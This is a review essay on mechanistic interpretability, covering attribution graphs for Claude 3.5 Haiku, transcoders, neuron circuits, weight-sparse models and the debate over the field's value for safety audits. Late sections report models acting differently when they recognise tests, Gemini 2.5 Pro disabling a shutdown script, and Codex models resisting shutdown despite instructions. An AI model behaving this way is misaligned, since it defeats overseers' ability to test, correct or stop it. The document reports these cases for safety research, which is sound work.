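*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised this answer, or it might reach it by first identifying the state as Texas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

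Interventions in the original model supported the two-step path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model output other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results.

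Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit of the sum and another its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the first path had added 9 and 9 while the second kept the tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

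Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. Some failures are hard to interpret. The researchers found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line, but only in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

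The table describes the largest transcoders for Haiku and for a small research model.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features, but nearly twice the reconstruction error. Within each model, larger transcoders gave smaller errors. When the features replaced the small model's MLP blocks without any error nodes, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.)

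### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one ends there. This matters most on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

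Because the method holds attention weights fixed, the graph also can't explain why an attention head attends where it does, though it can show what information the head moves. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of features on option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues' analysis of attention heads in Chinchilla had explained more of this step.

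Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, this method explains some attention patterns but rarely gives simple circuits, because the computation is spread across many heads.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what switched those features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which is again the kind of search with counterfactual prompts that the method was partly meant to make unnecessary.

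Even where a graph is complete, the replacement model could reach the same output differently from the original model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence predicted by the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features influence which others. A stricter test applied the same disturbance to both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

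The intervention experiments are also a weaker test of the graph than they appear. A direct effect between two features is almost certain to appear, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Only effects that pass through other features or reach the output provide new evidence. The researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values, or well above their usual activation, to change the answer. As earlier examples showed, activations that the model never produces can activate pathways it doesn't normally use. The Sacramento result is harder to explain this way, because the model gave a specific answer that the graph had predicted.

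Lindsey and colleagues accept most of these limits. They call the method a stepping stone and expect something other than cross-layer transcoders to replace it. They also warn against relying on it for safety audits, because it could easily miss dangerous reasoning in a model. Not finding such reasoning in the graphs is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent.

### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it can't merge two mechanisms the way averaging edge scores over many prompts can. But it doesn't show how many other prompts use the same path. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but don't establish where else it does.

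Comparing graphs from several prompts can sometimes answer this. Haiku uses some of the same addition features in plain sums and in very different texts that require adding. It also has features that respond to the same concept in several languages, and these make up a larger share of its features than they do in a smaller model. These are good signs that some mechanisms carry over between tasks.

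Comparing graphs from different prompts is harder when the transcoder has divided one concept among several features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features from larger transcoders tended to be active on fewer of the prompts. Two graphs may therefore have no features in common even though the model did the same thing on both prompts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues note that the generalisation they find is only a lower bound. Grouping features by hand hides the problem within one graph, but the groups depend on the researcher's judgement.

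The opposite approach is to ignore individual prompts and read the connection strengths between features directly from the weights. These strengths are the same for every prompt, but many are meaningless because millions of features share one residual stream, which gives nearly every pair some connection, even if the two features are never active together. In the 18-layer model, even in the top millionth of positive connections by strength, a significant share linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

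Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of this interference. But it also removes real connections in which one feature always suppresses another, because the two are never active together. The approach worked best on a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, most connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

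### What features cost, and what is available

Training the features is the main expense. Ameisen and colleagues give estimates for Gemma 2, an earlier family of open models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on an Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but training its transcoder takes 18 times as much computation because the transcoder also has more features and uses more training data. The training would take 160 days on one GPU. Researchers only need to train the transcoder once per model, and can then trace any number of prompts.

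Tracing is fast in practice, even though a graph needs one backward pass for each active feature it includes. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt in Haiku has about 4,700 in total. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a few seconds per graph for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, with each graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

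That study used *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for building, viewing and testing attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library in May of that year, along with a website for exploring the graphs. Others have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies it to images in a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

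The largest open collection of features is Gemma Scope 2, which covers every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Every layer of every model has sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders, but only the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters, have cross-layer transcoders.

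The likely reason is the amount of computation required. A cross-layer transcoder has separate weights for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and the one-billion-parameter model has 26, and this difference alone makes the larger model's transcoder 5.7 times as large. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping inactive features and starting training from features already learned for single layers. They confirmed on a test prompt that cross-layer transcoders explain a given share of the output with fewer features than single-layer ones.

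McDougall and colleagues also say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality. The open problems they list include feature splitting and the features that even large dictionaries miss. For some settings, the collection includes versions trained from different random starting points, so researchers can test whether the same features reappear. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and is more interested in using the existing tools to debug strange behaviour and analyse larger circuits.

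### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training learned features would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons worked as well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP block, where individual coordinates have no special status. Inside the block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to align with neurons.

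In tests on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons inside the blocks were about a hundredth of the size of circuits made of output coordinates. About 200 neurons, scored with relevance patching (RelP), were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which matched circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The search needed one backward pass per prompt and did not require trained features or error nodes.

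Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the same model. RelP selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Haiku, including Texas, capitals and the answer "Austin". Changing the activations of each group altered the model's answer as expected, except for the group that represents the concept of a state. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could usually change the top answer from the capital to the state. Finding similar intermediate steps in two models from different companies, with two kinds of unit, is some of the best evidence that the two-step account is not a product of the transcoder, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for.

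Ameisen and colleagues had found that, in their 18-layer model, transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave better graphs. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison set weakly active neurons to zero, and so never tested neurons with the full gradient-based tracing method. The two groups also used different models and measures, so neither result refutes the other. Comparisons of features with neurons in *MIB* and in Gemma 2 2B also gave mixed results.

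Tracing circuits through neurons avoids reconstruction error but not the other limits. RelP also holds attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to a token. Some neurons in the Austin circuit have descriptions that fit only loosely, such as one for words ending in "un". And 257 neurons for a one-word answer are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

### Models trained to be easier to trace

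Another option is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

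One of these circuits let researchers correctly predict how the model would fail on new prompts. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close the list with only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations in this field have passed a test on prompts so different from those used to find them.

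However, the method is impractical for large models, because weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models with the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models, but they hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use the circuits as a guide to what to look for in other models.

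They also trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the existing model, the existing model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

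Even single weights may be meaningful in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. But pruning can still mislead, because a pruned sparse model may do a task differently from the full one.

### Can language models read the graphs?

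Reading graphs takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often see the key mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours. The interventions take additional time. At two hours each, reading 1,000 graphs would take a full-time researcher about a year.

Arora and colleagues address this in *ADAG* (2026), which groups the neurons in a graph automatically. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then summarises what activates each group and what the group promotes. They applied it to the state capitals and to harmful medical advice in Llama-3.1 8B, and repeated the analyses in Qwen3 32B, which is larger than any model with an open cross-layer transcoder in Gemma Scope 2. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for the labelling.

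Automatic labels need checking, because even people mislabel features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues looked at examples of text that activated one feature and at first thought it meant "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums, they saw that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Features related to refusals or deception have no complete list of inputs to test, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

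*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that also automates the experiments. A researcher supplies a task and the components of its circuit. An AI agent then studies each component separately, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, and a language model groups the components by function. IOI is one of the example tasks, but it is a poor test because the language model may have been trained on Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit and could repeat it without relying on the experiments. Circuits that nobody has described, or that researchers have deliberately built into a model, would be a fairer test.

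## Do these limits count against mechanistic interpretability as a whole?

Critics take these failures as a sign that nobody will ever explain a large model through its parts, while defenders blame faults in particular methods, which better methods could correct. How much the failures matter depends on what an explanation is for, because some uses need a causal mapping that holds on every input and others need one that holds only on a single prompt.

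### The case against reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no small group of parts explains. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that a model reasons in steps a person could follow.

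They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could replace the weights, developers could presumably build a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to omit unusual cases, where risks often arise.

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) fits this description, since it matches GPT-2 small on average but reproduces only about 15% of the model's mistakes. The circuit that closes nested lists in a weight-sparse model is a counterexample, because it let researchers predict a failure on unusually long lists. The argument from size is strongest against a short explanation of a whole model. An explanation of how a model closes brackets can leave out what the model has learned about geography.

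Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is that more than a decade of work has delivered almost nothing. They give five examples:

- Feature visualisations, which show what activates a neuron in an image model, often look abstract, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.
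- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded most to other kinds in a different dataset.
- The Chinchilla study took months, and its explanation only partly survived a change of format.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The first three methods don't intervene on parts of the network, so their failures don't count directly against causal mappings. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the format change in Chinchilla as slight, but the smallest changes, such as new separators between the options, made no significant difference.

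They would put more resources into *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. But this approach also has a problem with transfer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

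### The case for continuing

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher who works on causal abstraction, answers sceptics point by point. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Kästner and Crook also recommend the strategies of the life sciences in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They add that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole, which a collection of separate circuits wouldn't provide. The comparison with biology supports mechanistic explanation in general, but it doesn't show that attention heads or neurons are the right parts to study.

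Potts thinks interpretability has already improved AI systems. The discovery of induction heads, for instance, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. On safety, he concedes that he has no success story. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step used circuit analysis. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability to support those tests and to prepare for when they stop working.

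Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares this understanding to using a debugger on faulty software. Someone who changes settings until a program works can't tell when it will fail again, but knowing why it works would give them a better chance of noticing in time.

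Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress. The IOI circuit has 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 each) and doesn't explain the MLP blocks. His group's circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a stricter test, in which the group replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training data. Wang and colleagues had used averages over sentences like those in the task.

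However, these circuits come from models trained to be simple, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in those models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

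Neuroscience has recovered from comparable mistakes. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Neuroscientists responded by re-examining their statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the salmon result to the plausible explanations that interpretability methods can produce for networks with random weights. The paper recommends a similar remedy, in which researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

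### What the field itself lists as unsolved

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, repeats many of the critics' complaints. They write that interpretability researchers have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that different methods have produced different explanations of the same behaviour. They recommend harder tests, such as predicting a model's unusual failures or replacing part of a network with a hand-built version. The most demanding test is to compare interpretability with other methods on practical tasks that were not chosen to favour it. So far, interpretability methods have not been consistently useful in such comparisons.

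The review also warns of "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying models and behaviours that are easier than average to explain. IOI is a typical case, since Wang and colleagues chose it for its simplicity. Success on such tasks makes an arbitrary task seem easier to explain than it is.

On scaling, Sharkey and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and that a full description of a model needs one for every layer. Even very large autoencoders lose a lot of information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues expect that automating the current methods would still not give satisfactory explanations. They accept that complete reverse engineering may fail,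 perhaps because the parts prove too complex or too numerous to use.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved to a position between these two. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave up complete reverse engineering as their goal. Progress had disappointed them, in their own work and in other people's. Self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders still had significant error. Models had also begun to act over many steps and use tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a one-word answer.

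The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured success by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations. Afterwards they couldn't say what a given improvement was worth. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

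They now choose a *proxy task*, a test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting one steering vector for this awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The vector came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

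In a second example, which needed no access to the model's activations, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues don't want reverse engineering to stop. They think a network has some clear structure behind its main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made progress only on the clear structure. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In a comment on the team's post, Hendrycks welcomed the change and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

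Others think the DeepMind team has conceded too much. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a demand for early results would have discouraged work on both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if a method has to outscore simpler ones, researchers will keep it for its score, whether or not it gives any understanding. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do.

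Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the real goal also fail the task. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

### New optimism in late 2026

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned whether networks are as tangled as most researchers believe. Cammarata had helped establish the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together, as in a well-known neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now considers this view a misreading and argues that neurons usually grow from one concept into related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy",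 and finally "do it yourself".

He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper that followed in November, reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions help predict when they fire. If these findings hold up, researchers could trace circuits without first training a second network, as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas example.

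*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes several sceptical reactions. Potts, though a defender of the field, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

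A forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), raises the question of coverage. Elhage and colleagues originally wanted to reverse engineer models to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in future models. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not predict it in the unusual situations that matter most for this purpose.

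### Which claims need a mapping that holds everywhere?

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to show how claims can go beyond their evidence. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has shown that the intervention works under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that these activations are the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around refusals. Several mechanisms could produce the same results on the test prompts but behave differently on others. To extend the claim to new prompts, the researcher has to state what should stay the same and check that it does.

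In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged this partly by verbs such as "encodes", so the figure measures loose wording and doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

How far a mapping must hold depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the evidence must cover |
|---|---|
| A certain step led the model to give this answer | One prompt, with controlled changes to the activations |
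| The model has a mechanism for a certain behaviour | At least one prompt on which the mechanism operates |
| A monitor catches most cases of a behaviour | The range of situations in which people will use the model |
| An edit removes a behaviour and changes nothing else | Every form of that behaviour, and the model's other tasks |
| The model has no mechanism for a certain behaviour | Every possible input, and every part of the network that could matter |

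The shortage of mappings that transfer does little to weaken the first two claims. Lindsey and colleagues could show that Claude 3.5 Haiku identified Texas on the way to "Austin" without knowing how it answers other questions. A complete explanation is still hard to establish because, as a comment on Gao's post points out, a perfect answer to even one question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. But on a single prompt, a researcher can at least measure how much of the output the explanation does not account for.

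Confusion over priorities may fully explain Gemini's behaviour in the test used in the Gemini investigation and still not explain why another model resists shutdown. The safety research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, OpenAI's models for programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even when told that it took priority.

Edits need evidence from a much wider range of wordings and tasks. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes the aim of tracing problems to their causes and making "surgical edits to robustly fix them". Such edits have to work on new wordings and leave other tasks unaffected, so the problems of transfer and specificity both apply. They apply equally to the changes Hendrycks and Hiscott make through representation engineering.

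None of these positions comes with a method for establishing that a dangerous mechanism is absent, which is the hardest claim to support. Representation engineering and proxy tasks can show that a model behaves well under the conditions tested. If Cammarata's estimate is right, tens of thousands of the about 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B's MLP blocks would still be unexplained. A dangerous mechanism could also consist of neurons that look harmless individually. Gao's programme aims at complete understanding, but he says it might not be possible.

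An audit can still be useful without such a guarantee, because finding a dangerous mechanism takes only one good local explanation. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous mechanism, and an audit detects it in half of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has the mechanism from 10% to about 5%. To do this calculation for a real audit, researchers would need to estimate how often the method misses a mechanism, for example by testing it on models with deliberately planted ones.
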